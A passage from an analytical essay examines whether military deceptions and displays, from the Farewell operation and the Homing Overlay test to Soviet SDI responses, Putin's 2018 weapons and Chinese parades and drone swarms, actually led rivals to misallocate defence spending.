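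Good evidence supports the account of Soviet espionage. Vetrov's documents exposed the KGB's network of technology collectors, and France alone expelled 47 Soviet officials. The evidence for the deception comes mainly from Weiss and a few colleagues. Oleson says that Casey insisted on great secrecy and that the operation left no paper trail, which would explain the lack of documents but doesn't corroborate the deception.

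The accounts also disagree about whether the Soviets detected the operation. Weiss says they never did. Oleson reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, warned the KGB that the Americans might be feeding it false data about the space shuttle, and that the Soviets eventually realized they had been stealing bogus technology.

The Soviet space shuttle is a doubtful example. Weiss says that it was a design NASA had rejected. Oleson lists it among the items that Americans supplied from 1982 and adds that it never flew. But the Soviet government had approved its shuttle programme in 1976, so the Farewell operation can't have started it. The shuttle Buran did fly, orbiting the Earth and landing without a crew in November 1988. That was its only flight, and the programme may well have been a poor use of money.

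The best-known part of the story is also the least certain. Thomas Reed, a former National Security Council staff member, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had planted faulty control software on a Siberian gas pipeline and caused an enormous explosion in 1982. Weiss, writing eight years earlier, mentioned the flawed turbines but neither the software nor an explosion. The scholar Thomas Rid, whom Oleson quotes, found no 1982 media reports confirming the blast, and the American government has released nothing to support Reed's account. The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* quotes the former head of the regional KGB office, who had his service's reputation to protect and who agreed that a pipeline had exploded but blamed poor construction.

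Reed's timetable is also tight. He said the software ran normally for four or five months before it failed, and versions of the story date the explosion anywhere from April to October 1982. Weiss made his proposal only in January, so an April explosion is impossible on Reed's account, and a summer one would have left the CIA very little time to alter the software and get it to Siberia. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) announced that researchers had filed freedom-of-information requests about the episode.

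William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, later said that the administration had wanted "to divert priority Soviet resources to meeting future US capabilities beyond their grasp". Clark was clearly describing an intent to steer Soviet spending, but he was referring to the whole policy towards Moscow, including the real American arms buildup.

### The *Blücher* and the *Invincible* class

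The story of the German armoured cruiser *Blücher* is a popular example of a state tricked into building the wrong ship. In 1906 Britain began building three cruisers of the *Invincible* class. The German navy believed they would carry 9.2-inch guns and designed the *Blücher*, with twelve 8.2-inch guns, to match them. The British ships actually carried eight 12-inch guns. By the usual account, German officials learned this just after settling on their design, too late to change it. The *Blücher* was outclassed before it entered service, and British ships sank it at the Battle of Dogger Bank in January 1915.

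Some writers say that the British Admiralty planted the false figure. It certainly kept the new ships' armament secret, but secrecy alone could have produced the mistake. Britain's previous armoured cruisers carried 9.2-inch guns, so a German officer with no inside information would have expected the same guns on the new ships. Without an Admiralty order or a record of someone passing on the figure, the *Blücher* case is better evidence that secrecy can distort a rival's spending than that deception can.

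The German mistake was also short-lived. About a year after starting the *Blücher*, Germany began the *Von der Tann*, a battlecruiser with eight 11-inch guns. The *Von der Tann* sank the British battlecruiser *Indefatigable* at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

### What the rival builds with the money

A sender can sometimes influence how a rival spends its money, but it does not control what the rival's designers do with that money. Suppose the rival's wasted effort is worth W to the sender, a real weapon would do the sender harm H, and the research has probability q of producing that weapon. The deception benefits the sender on average only if (1 − q)W is greater than qH, so q must be below W/(W + H). If the weapon would do twenty times as much harm as the waste does good, the sender has to be more than 95% sure that the research will fail.

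The chemists at Edgewood could not be sure that Soviet chemists would also fail to make the agent usable. They knew which methods they had tried, but not what Soviet chemists would try next. They had also rejected the agent as unsuitable for American weapons, and another army might have had different requirements. A judgment that a weapon is a dead end can also become outdated, as it did for germ weapons once genetic engineering arrived.

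If the rival would have done the research anyway, the calculation overstates both the danger and the benefit of the deception, because the sender is responsible only for what the deception added. Zilinskas's evidence suggests that the American reports may have added rather little to the Soviet germ-weapons programme, and they are unlikely to have wasted much Soviet money unless they made the programme larger.

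Sabotage carries less of this risk. The new owner of a chip that fails in service learns little from it, while a formula for a lethal agent, or a report that the Americans consider a field worth pursuing in secret, gives scientists a reason to start work. The scientists also have their own aims. Ovchinnikov seems to have wanted modern biology laboratories, and he got them by promising weapons.

The germ-weapons story also did harm by falsely implying that the United States was breaking its word. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had all been required to attend KGB briefings, where officers said that the Americans were still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but American intelligence had been spreading a story that supported the officers' claim.

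## Missile defence and bomber displays in American and Soviet records

In the early 1980s the US Army planned to fake a hit in a missile-defence test that it expected the Soviet Union to watch. Cassidy and the Farewell planners had passed false documents and parts in secret, but this deception depended on a public event. American auditors later examined the test records. The papers of Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee adviser, show which missile-defence projects Moscow was funding in the same years, making this one of very few cases with evidence from both governments.

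### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The Army began the Homing Overlay Experiment in 1977 to learn whether an interceptor could destroy a warhead in space by running into it. Earlier American interceptors carried nuclear explosives because they could not steer accurately enough to hit a warhead directly. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an official history in an Army magazine, describes how the Army launched a dummy warhead from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and sent up an interceptor about twenty minutes later. The interceptor found the target with a heat sensor and, just before impact, opened a 13-foot net to catch it. The first three flights missed, but the fourth hit the target on 10 June 1984 at a combined speed of more than four miles a second.

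Nine years later, on 18 August 1993, the *New York Times* reported that the hit was a fraud, citing four unnamed former Reagan administration officials. According to a same-day summary in the Los Angeles Times, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, the officials said that project staff had rigged the test as part of a programme to feed Moscow "half-truths and lies", and that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had approved it. They also said that the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countering the American programme. The Independent repeated the claim that radio beacons had guaranteed the collision.

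Officials who knew the tests denied this, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* argued that the charge might well be false. Aviation Week (1993) reported that the Army denied the charge but admitted that people could have misinterpreted some of its actions.

Congress asked its auditors to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Defense Department had a plan to make near misses look like hits and so raise Moscow's opinion of American missile defence. The plan covered the first two flights, and the department dropped it before the third. In the fourth flight the interceptor hit the target and destroyed it without explosives. The target carried a beacon, but according to the Army history, which quotes the investigators, the beacon was for tracking from the ground and the interceptor had no receiver for it.

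GAO also found that the Army had made the target easier for the heat sensor to see and had not reported this to Congress. The auditors thought the change was reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work. But a foreign analyst who took the hit as proof that the interceptor could find an ordinary warhead would have overestimated the interceptor. The Army history mentions neither this change nor the deception plan.

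The success the public saw in 1984 was therefore mostly genuine, and the planned deception never took place. The newspaper's sources may have remembered a real plan but linked it to the wrong flight.

Mahnken gives a slightly different version, in which the test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, and gave up only because all three early attempts missed by so much. In either version, a fake hit needed an interceptor that could pass near its target, so this bluff was much harder to stage than a flypast. Mahnken lists other reasons why the department abandoned it. After two misses, the system was hard to present as reliable. If Moscow had found out, it would have begun to doubt American technical superiority in general. As the missile-defence programme grew, it also became harder to keep consistent with a false story, and managers wanted the staff for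 other work.

It is less clear that the planners wanted to steer Soviet spending. The first flight took place in February 1983, and Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on 23 March, so the Army must have made its plan before SDI existed. GAO describes the aim as influencing Soviet perceptions and arms control talks. Mahnken says the programme began as a way to deny Moscow accurate information and later became an attempt to make it spend, but his source is the *New York Times* article. The claim about spending therefore comes from the same unnamed officials whose account of the fourth flight GAO rejected.

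### What Moscow approved

The officials' claim about tens of billions of dollars is easier to test, because Podvig has reconstructed the Soviet decisions in some detail.

Soviet engineers already had reasons to doubt that beam weapons would stop missiles. Their own laser project for missile defence, Terra-3, had ended in 1978 after failing to reach the performance it needed. Reagan's speech did not cause an immediate rush to respond. Kataev's notes list about 20 meetings of the Military Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons work, for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not link the subject of any of them to the American initiative.

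The commission appointed a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. This was a good forecast, and it shows that Soviet experts could discount the American programme while it was still new. But internal reports also recommended further research on beam weapons, which Podvig thinks may have helped industry argue for money.

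In August 1984, about eleven weeks after the Homing Overlay hit, the Soviet ministry responsible for missiles and spacecraft ordered a demonstration version of Skif, the space-based laser. Despite the close timing, Podvig finds no direct evidence that SDI as a whole, let alone this test, caused the decision. He thinks the most likely reason is that the giant Energiya rocket, which would carry Skif, was nearly ready.

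The other project was Kontakt, a rocket for attacking satellites from a MiG-31 fighter. The United States tested a similar weapon on 13 November 1984, and the Soviet government approved Kontakt two weeks later. Podvig calls this a direct response, and it is the clearest case in his study of an American test leading to Soviet spending. The American weapon was real. Two weeks is very fast for such a decision, so the designers had probably already prepared the proposal and were waiting for an occasion.

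The main Soviet decision came on 15 July 1985, when the leadership approved two research packages, D-20 and SK-1000. D-20 covered ground-based defences, including the system around Moscow and several schemes for protecting missile silos. SK-1000 covered space-based defences, anti-satellite weapons, and research into striking targets on Earth from orbit. The leadership wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case it decided that the country needed a full missile defence, but it did not commit to deploying anything.

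The table follows some of the main projects, using Podvig's dates.

| Project | Purpose | Origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Defending the Moscow region | Approved in 1978 | Entered experimental service in 1989 |
| Skif | Laser in orbit for attacking satellites | Begun in 1976 | Mock-up lost in May 1987, work stopped by September |
| IS-MU | Upgraded anti-satellite interceptor | Under way by 1984 | In service from 1991 to 1993 |
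| Kontakt | Anti-satellite rocket launched from a fighter | Approved in November 1984 | Interceptor never flew |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptor launched from a missile silo | New in 1985 | One interceptor test in 1990, and its upper stage became a space booster |

The most expensive items were old ones. Soviet cost estimates, which Podvig considers very unreliable, put a later package of anti-satellite work at about 5% of the cost of D-20 and less than 1% of the cost of SK-1000. By those estimates, SK-1000 cost more than five times as much as D-20, because industry had included its launchers and satellites in it. Gerold Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, cites a cost of 16.5 billion roubles for the Energiya rocket and the Buran shuttle alone.

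A figure of tens of billions probably comes from adding up everything in the two Soviet packages, but only what SDI added to them could count as misallocation. Most of the new projects never got beyond paper research.

SDI did distort some of the work. The July 1985 decision required Skif to fly as early as 1986, although the laser was not ready and the spacecraft would be little more than a mock-up. Industry leaders wanted the flight to show that they could build large military systems in space, and so help justify the rest of the package. Soviet industry was thus responding to an American programme with a capability display of its own, partly for its own government. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests, because they would have embarrassed Soviet diplomats trying to ban such weapons. The rocket flew well on 15 May 1987, but a guidance fault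 sent the spacecraft into the Pacific.

### The cheaper answer

By 1987 the Soviet government had largely lost interest in copying SDI. The military had set requirements for missile defence that available technology could not meet, and a coming treaty on medium-range missiles in Europe would remove part of the threat that the Moscow system was supposed to stop.

Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on limits to SDI, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American shield. The government approved the resulting programme, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), in August 1987. Its engineers proposed shortening the time a missile spends under power, when it is easiest to see. They also proposed spinning the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, coating it with heat-absorbing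 material, and adding decoys and manoeuvring warheads. One study looked at giving the heavy SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that it would become eight targets early in its flight.

A companion programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack the American satellites directly, and it cost less than 1% as much as SK-1000. Podvig says most of the projects used proven technology and needed no breakthroughs.

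The Soviet government implemented none of the Protivodeystviye measures. They were contingency plans in case arms control failed or the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet missile forces were also partway through a modernisation begun around 1983, and engineers could add new features only to the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s. The plans gave the leadership enough confidence to negotiate without paying for the hardware. A rival that responds this way misallocates little, even if it believes most of what it has seen.

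SDI also failed to persuade Moscow that long-range missiles were a poor investment, which some of its American supporters had hoped for. Soviet designers concentrated on making their missiles better at getting through defences.

### Whether SDI broke Soviet confidence

Others argue that SDI mattered because it frightened Soviet leaders, regardless of its effect on their budget. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that they "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat" and thought that American technical potential "had scored again". Mahnken takes such recollections as evidence that the American technological challenge had a marked effect. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought that SDI might have pushed the Soviets "over the edge". Yonas also notes that Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser,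 reportedly called SDI the greatest sting operation in history.

Yonas disagrees with them. He says that SDI had few technical accomplishments in 1986 and that "there was no sting, there was no plan". He thinks the programme did its main damage at Reykjavik. Gorbachev insisted that the Americans keep their research in the laboratory, Reagan refused, and they missed a chance to start abolishing nuclear weapons.

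Briefing papers for Gorbachev support the claim that he was alarmed. His advisers told him that the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in research on space-based defences, and that the Americans thought a layered system should let through no more than 0.1% of attacking missiles. The advisers also expected the United States to begin full-scale development of X-ray lasers and other beam weapons in the second half of the 1990s. Velikhov recalled that Soviet negotiators and military experts were convinced the Americans would put weapons in space by 1990. These beliefs were far more pessimistic than his own commission's report.

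Yonas suggests that false information from the Farewell operation might have been behind this advice, but offers no evidence. Reagan's public claims are a more obvious source. Kenneth Adelman, Reagan's arms control director, thought the president had vastly exaggerated SDI's promise by saying a system could be ready within a very few years. Reagan seems to have believed in SDI, so his exaggeration may have been an accidental decoy. George Shultz, his secretary of state, knew how little SDI had achieved and wanted to trade it for real concessions. He advised Reagan to give Moscow "the sleeves from our vest" and let the Soviets think they had the overcoat. That would have been a deliberate bluff, but Shultz wanted it to produce an arms agreement, not Soviet spending.

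Soviet officials feared the American missile shield partly because it might be used to attack, whether or not it worked as a defence. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, writes that they preferred the term "space-strike weapons", because a laser that could destroy a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground. Gorbachev made this argument in a letter to Reagan in June 1985. Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, had reached a similar conclusion the month before, calculating that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn down cities within minutes. Physicists who advised the State Department agreed in 1986 that such attacks were technically possible, but thought nuclear weapons would be much more effective.

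Moscow was partly reacting to a correct reading of what SDI technology could do if someone built it, but it misjudged the timing. Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, said that if the Americans oversold SDI, "we Russians overbought it".

The witnesses also had personal reasons to remember events as they did. Velikhov and Sagdeev, who both denied that SDI had brought down the Soviet Union, had advised Gorbachev that the system would not work. Oleg Baklanov, who ran the Soviet arms industry, called SDI a bluff that Gorbachev had used as a pretext for surrender, but he had taken part in the 1991 coup against Gorbachev. American officials who said they had deceived the Soviets were claiming a share of the credit for winning the Cold War.

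Even if Gorbachev was as frightened as Dobrynin and his briefing papers suggest, he did not respond by spending more. Yonas and Podvig both think he wanted limits on SDI partly because he doubted he could hold back his own arms industry without them. The fear led him to negotiate, and once his experts had outlined a cheap countermeasure, he was willing to sign a treaty on medium-range missiles in 1987 without settling SDI. Westwick adds that Moscow kept linking SDI to the talks on long-range missiles until 1989.

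### High-flying aircraft and Soviet air defence

Advocates of steering a rival's budget have also pointed to American bombers, because the Soviet Union spent so much on air defence. Mahnken claims that the MiG-25 and the SA-5 were responses to three fast, high-flying American aircraft, the F-108, the XB-70 and the A-12. His claim rests on a single page in a 1991 history of the MiG design bureau, which is thin support for explaining why a government bought two major weapons.

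The Air Force cancelled the F-108 interceptor before one flew, and the XB-70 bomber never got beyond two prototypes. But the third aircraft, the A-12, was a CIA spy plane that flew missions in the 1960s, and its successor, the SR-71, stayed in service for more than twenty years. The high-flying U-2 had also crossed the Soviet Union until 1960. Even with perfect information about American programmes, a Soviet planner would still have wanted weapons that could reach aircraft at that altitude, though perhaps fewer of them.

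In January 1987 Weinberger told Congress that the American ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had forced Moscow to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in strategic air defence. In July 1989 the Air Force put the figure at more than $350 billion over twenty years, according to *B-2 Is Key to U.S. Defense Strategy, Congress Told*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The two estimates may cover different periods or different kinds of air defence. At the Air Force's rate of about $17.5 billion a year, $120 billion would pay for roughly seven years.

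Neither figure measures waste. "Equivalent" presumably means what the same equipment and troops would have cost at American prices, which can differ greatly from what the Soviet Union gave up to get them. Most of the money went to defending against a real threat, since the United States had hundreds of B-52s that could carry nuclear weapons to Soviet cities. According to Mahnken, the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons from 1945 to the early 1960s, and air defence later settled at about 15% of the military budget. Given that history, it would have bought many radars in any case. American bombers may have kept the spending high, but nobody can say how much of the $120 billion they caused.

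The Soviet military is usually said to have raised its air defence budget by 8% a year after the F-117 stealth aircraft entered service. Mahnken takes this figure from Westwick's 2020 book *Stealth* and does not say which years it covers or whether it is adjusted for inflation. For comparison, the CIA (1981) estimated that total Soviet defence spending had grown by about 4% a year in real terms for fifteen years, and expected it to continue at that rate until 1985. If the 8% is also a real rate, air defence spending was growing about twice as fast as total defence spending.

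The extra money would still have been modest. If air defence began at 15% of the military budget and grew at 8% for five years while the total grew at 4%, its share would rise to about 18%. If the 8% was not adjusted for inflation, the share would rise less.

The growth rate of the overall Soviet defence budget is uncertain. According to a press cutting in the Reagan Library from the argument over the 1984 budget, some analysts thought it might not be growing at all. If so, an 8% rise in air defence spending would stand out more, but the money would have come from other Soviet forces.

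The timing also weakens the case that the F-117 caused the increase in Soviet air defences, because the Pentagon kept the aircraft secret for its first five years in service. Soviet officials had known from the American press since 1975 that the United States was working on stealth, and Harold Brown confirmed it in 1980. They could also see that Reagan had revived the B-1 in 1981 and the Air Force was buying cruise missiles, which fly low and are hard to detect. Any of these could explain the new radars and interceptors, and nobody has published a Soviet document that attributes the increase to the F-117.

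The Soviet spending on air defences may well have been ineffective against stealth aircraft. American analysts estimated in 1985 that Soviet defences would remain vulnerable to these aircraft for at least ten years, because their sensors were limited and Soviet development was slow. But the new radars would still have worked against B-52s and B-1s. Like the B-1, stealth aircraft could do roughly what the Americans hoped, so the United States imposed these costs without deception. American planners also intended to impose them, since one of their main arguments for buying the B-2 was that Moscow would have to pay for better air defences.

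### Industries that need a rival

On both sides, those who gained most from a rival's display were often people who wanted to build something similar. M. I. Gerasev, of the Soviet institute that studied the United States and Canada, recalled "plenty of zealots" who welcomed SDI and arrived with complete projects, expecting funding.

Podvig describes several Soviet weapons projects whose backers used American programmes to justify them. The designers of Kontakt relied on the proven argument that the Soviet Union had to have whatever the Americans had, and did not bother to describe the project as an answer to SDI. NPO Mashinostroyeniya, the only Soviet missile design bureau without a long-range missile under development, presented its gliding warhead as a way through American defences. It got its project in February 1987, when enthusiasm for SDI-style work was already fading. When the Foreign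 Ministry tried to cancel the IS-MU anti-satellite system in 1989 and 1990 to help its negotiators, industry argued that the country would need it to destroy SDI satellites, or at least as something to bargain with. The system entered service in April 1991, by which time the threat had almost disappeared, and Russia retired it 28 months later.

American officials used Soviet spending in the same way. Weinberger cited its growth to justify a budget request for 1984 that was 10% above the previous year's after inflation. When some intelligence analysts concluded that the growth might have stopped, one specialist told a reporter that the implications were "so political that it's dangerous to even talk about". The Air Force published its $350 billion estimate while it was trying to save the B-2 in Congress. It argued that the bomber would make those Soviet defences largely useless, so a larger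 Soviet investment strengthened the case for the bomber.

A decoy display could be expensive for the side that staged it. The United States spent more than $30 billion on SDI before Les Aspin, the defence secretary, declared it finished in May 1993. Sources told the *New York Times* that false information meant for Moscow had helped persuade Congress to fund the programme. GAO found no evidence that the Defense Department had misrepresented the fourth Homing Overlay test to Congress, but found that Congress never heard about the deception plan. Baklanov expected the United States to spend enormous sums on SDI for nothing, and he wanted Soviet money to go to weapons against American satellites. He was not entirely right, because the Army used the collision method from the Homing Overlay Experiment in the missile defences that the United States later deployed. Still, SDI clearly raised American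 spending by more than any increase in Soviet spending that Podvig could attribute to it.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a new national missile shield, and in May he announced a design called Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit and a price of $175 billion. China and Russia had already criticised the idea in a joint statement on 8 May, calling it deeply destabilising and saying that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons and would prepare the United States to fight in space. After Trump's announcement the Chinese foreign ministry again stressed the system's offensive uses and warned of an arms race in orbit. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder at first, saying that the shield was a matter for the United States to decide and that events would require new talks on strategic stability.

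Gorbachev raised much the same objections in 1985, while his experts were telling him that the technology was far off. Such protests are therefore weak evidence of what Beijing or Moscow believes Golden Dome will do, and weaker evidence of what either will spend. The Soviet record suggests checking instead whether they relabel projects they were already funding.

Russia has at least one such project ready in Avangard, which grew out of the gliding warhead of 1987. President Putin unveiled Avangard in March 2018, and Russia declared it operational in December 2019. Russian officials could now ask for more of these weapons as an answer to Golden Dome.

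## Parades, swarm videos and drone strike footage

Putin presented Avangard and several other new weapons in March 2018, some of them only as computer animations. Outsiders can now check most of those animations against tests, satellite photographs and combat in Ukraine. They can also check some of the aircraft China has paraded in Beijing, but very little of what Chinese television has broadcast about drone swarms. Governments have published almost nothing about how they planned these displays, so the best guide to intent is usually who was watching and what the government stood to gain from impressing them.

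### The weapons in Putin's speech

Cole (November 2026) reports in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* that technical problems have delayed some of the weapons. The table uses the six listed in Charter 97's *Ядерное фиаско Кремля* (2026), a Russian-language summary of his article. That list mistakenly includes Zircon, which Putin announced a year after the speech, instead of the laser he presented as the sixth weapon.

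| Weapon | Type | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Heavy intercontinental missile | Failed tests, then signs of deployment in Siberia in 2026 |
| Avangard | Gliding nuclear warhead | Russia declared it operational in December 2019 |
| Kinzhal | Missile launched from a fighter | Russia has fired it at Ukraine with conventional warheads |
| Zircon | Missile launched from ships | Russia has fired it at Ukraine with conventional warheads |
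| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo | Russia announced a test in October 2025 |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Doubtful tests in 2018, then an announced long flight in October 2025 |

Kinzhal is the best test of Putin's claims because Russia has used it in a war. He said the missile could get past any existing or planned air defence. That proved false in May 2023, when a Ukrainian crew shot one down with an American-made Patriot, which the Pentagon confirmed. A defence ministry that believed him might have paid for a new interceptor when one it already owned could sometimes shoot down this real but oversold missile.

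Outsiders had good reason to doubt the stranger weapons. *Putin's wonder weapons*, a collection of Arms Control Wonk posts and podcasts, includes a June 2018 episode on reports that the nuclear-powered cruise missile kept crashing. Sarmat also failed repeatedly. But in May 2026 Putin congratulated his forces on a successful Sarmat launch and promised to deploy the missile by the end of the year, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet. *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures* (Murdoch, 2026) cites an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, in which satellite photographs suggest that Russia is preparing the missile for combat duty. Sarmat is now more than an animation, though it may still be unreliable.

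Putin gave the speech 17 days before a presidential election, so Russian voters were an obvious audience. He was also addressing Washington, presenting the weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defence and complaining that nobody had listened to Russia before. If American leaders had responded by building much more missile defence, they would have done the opposite of what he was asking for. No published Russian document shows that he wanted them to waste money. The speech is closer to Khrushchev's missile boasts, except that most of the weapons Putin presented eventually appeared.

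### Mock-ups in Beijing

China held large military parades in 2015, 2019 and 2025. The 2015 parade introduced the DF-26, a missile that can reach the American island of Guam. The Chinese defence ministry confirmed in April 2018 that the missile was in service.

Before the 2019 parade, Major General Tan Min told reporters that "all weapons on display at the parade are in active service". DefenseMirror's *New GJ-11 Stealth Combat Drone with Flying Wing Design* inferred from this that the GJ-11, an uncrewed stealth aircraft making its public debut, had joined the armed forces. The Aviationist's *China Exhibits New Sharp Sword UCAV During Military Parade* (2019) also called the drone operational.

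TWZ's *China's Stealthy GJ-11 'Mysterious Dragon' Soars Out Of The Shadows* says that the GJ-11 drone China showed in the parade was a mock-up, which is almost certainly right. A prototype had flown in 2013, but in a much less stealthy form. For years, outsiders saw the finished design mainly at test sites and in parades. Then satellites photographed three GJ-11s at Shigatse, an air base in Tibet, where they stayed from 6 August to 5 September 2025. In November the Chinese air force released a video with its first official pictures of the real aircraft, flying beside a crewed stealth fighter. TWZ thought the video alone did not prove that the drone was in regular service.

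The official assurance in 2019 was about six years early. It was misleading, but it would not necessarily have led a rival to misallocate investment. A ministry that needs twelve years to field a new weapon and began its response in 2019 would still have been about six years from finishing when the real drones appeared at Shigatse.

China also paraded a mock-up of the GJ-11 on 3 September 2025, while the three real ones were in Tibet. The CH-7 appeared as a mock-up at the 2018 Zhuhai air show, and TWZ reports that someone on the ground filmed the real aircraft in flight in November 2025. An analyst who spots a mock-up therefore learns very little about whether the aircraft exists.

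### The 2025 parade

Chinese officials gave the same assurance before the 2025 parade, with Major General Wu Zeke saying that everything on display would be active-duty equipment (Aita, 2025, *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*). Aita, a researcher at the Japanese defence ministry's institute, largely believed him and concluded that a new stealth drone, designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, was very probably entering mass production. Many Western analysts had expected China to deploy an earlier version in quantity no sooner than 2029.

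Aita had other evidence, since the manufacturer had shown related models in 2021 and 2024. He also noted that a similar American drone, the YFQ-42A, had first flown only a week before the parade, and suggested that China was moving faster. But the Chinese drone was carried past on a truck rather than flown. His argument also depends heavily on an official assurance that had applied to a mock-up six years earlier.

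Kadidal (2025), in *China accelerates air combat modernisation*, an analysis for the defence publisher Janes, reported that serial numbers on the new combat drones resembled those of a unit at Hotan, an air base in western China that analysts regard as a test site. The two largest had no tails, and Janes judged that they were probably prototypes in operational testing. One seemed to have folding wings, as if for use on an aircraft carrier, but it lacked the tail hook and strengthened landing gear that carrier aircraft need. TWZ, in *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade*, could not tell whether one of these large drones was flyable or "a very authentic mock-up".

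Serial numbers can also mislead. Four uncrewed helicopters in the parade carried the numbers of operational navy aircraft, but Janes later found footage of the type in trials aboard a ship and could not say whether it had entered service. In April 2026 the head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that the parade had mixed deployed weapons with developmental ones (The Washington Times, 2026). This contradicts General Wu's account, and the evidence so far supports the American one.

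The parades have nonetheless been a fairly good guide to what China will eventually have. Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* says that most new systems in past parades did enter service. Army Recognition notes that outsiders had once considered some of them, including the GJ-11, to be only concepts. A sensible default is to treat a paraded drone as a real programme that may be several years from giving ordinary units a drone they can use.

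The parade's main purpose seems to have been deterrence and national pride. A defence ministry spokesman said afterwards, "Only by being able to fight can we stop war." Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, likewise interprets it as a signal to the United States, Taiwan, Japan and India in *PLA's Unmanned Warfare Trajectory from 2019 to 2025 Military Parade*. According to Asia Society's *China's Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout*, the parade did not include two new stealth fighters that China had reportedly been testing since 2024. These were China's most alarming aircraft, and a government trying to scare rivals into spending would have had good reason to fly them over Beijing. Photographs of both were already circulating abroad, so secrecy doesn't fully explain the omission.

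### One soldier and 200 drones

On 20 January 2026 Chinese state television showed a drone swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. According to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, the broadcaster said one soldier could control more than 200 drones while software divided up the tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and attack. The news site DroneXL (2026) called the test a technical milestone that should worry anyone following America's drone programme.

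A second display, on 25 March, showed Atlas, a system that launches drones from a truck. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, the footage included three similar-looking targets, and the broadcaster said one person controlled the whole operation. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state company, says one person can control 96 drones.

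"One soldier controls 200 drones" can describe very different things. The soldier might press a button to send each drone along a precomputed route, as one operator does with thousands of drones in a light show. Or the drones might find their own targets, divide them up and carry on after losing contact with the operator. Both can look the same on television. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) similarly told a congressional commission that a vehicle's lack of crew indicates little about how far it can act for itself. He thought then that no Chinese weapon had meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. His testimony is nearly three years old, and he warned that China could make breakthroughs in secret.

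CETC's engineers say their drones can complete a mission with no signal at all. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, finds this somewhat credible because Chinese civilian firms have made similar claims, but those claims are also unverified. Stokes gives a better reason to take the engineers' claim seriously, noting that Chinese commercial companies had already shown a world-class ability to fly AI-dependent swarms.

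CETC's own research institute published the most useful corrective in September 2026, an article on the state of Chinese swarms. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarised it for the state newspaper *Global Times*. The institute said people are easily impressed by hundreds of drones flying together, but "looking impressive is not the same as being ...". By its account, China has mastered formation flying and task-sharing in large groups of identical drones, but still has trouble with mixed groups under heavy jamming, spotting small targets against a cluttered background, and adapting to an enemy that also adapts. The institute also complained of duplicated projects and companies that care more about hype than results.

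The institute wanted more money for testing and may have wanted to embarrass competitors, so it had reasons to stress the gaps. Still, a state using swarm footage to exaggerate its abilities abroad would be unlikely to let a state newspaper print this list in English. Chinese officers also have doubts. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes writers in the military's newspaper who think drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. If junior officers have to wait for permission, a 200-drone swarm would be less useful than the video suggests.

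Chinese units train with drones and against them, and Morris and colleagues say the military has made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements. But the January swarm was a university test and the Atlas footage was a demonstration, and neither shows an ordinary unit using such a system.

### Robot dogs in named units

In 2024, footage of Chinese robot dogs carrying rifles prompted American lawmakers to ask for a threat assessment (Shane, 2024, *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*). China has since shown robot dogs with particular units on particular dates, which makes their use easier to trace. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) collects reports of these appearances among the forces facing India and finds robot dogs in all four main army formations there. The appearances include a logistics exercise in January 2025,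 a reconnaissance drill at 5,300 metres that July, and a drill in Tibet in December in which the robots scouted, cleared mines, fired weapons and moved medical supplies.

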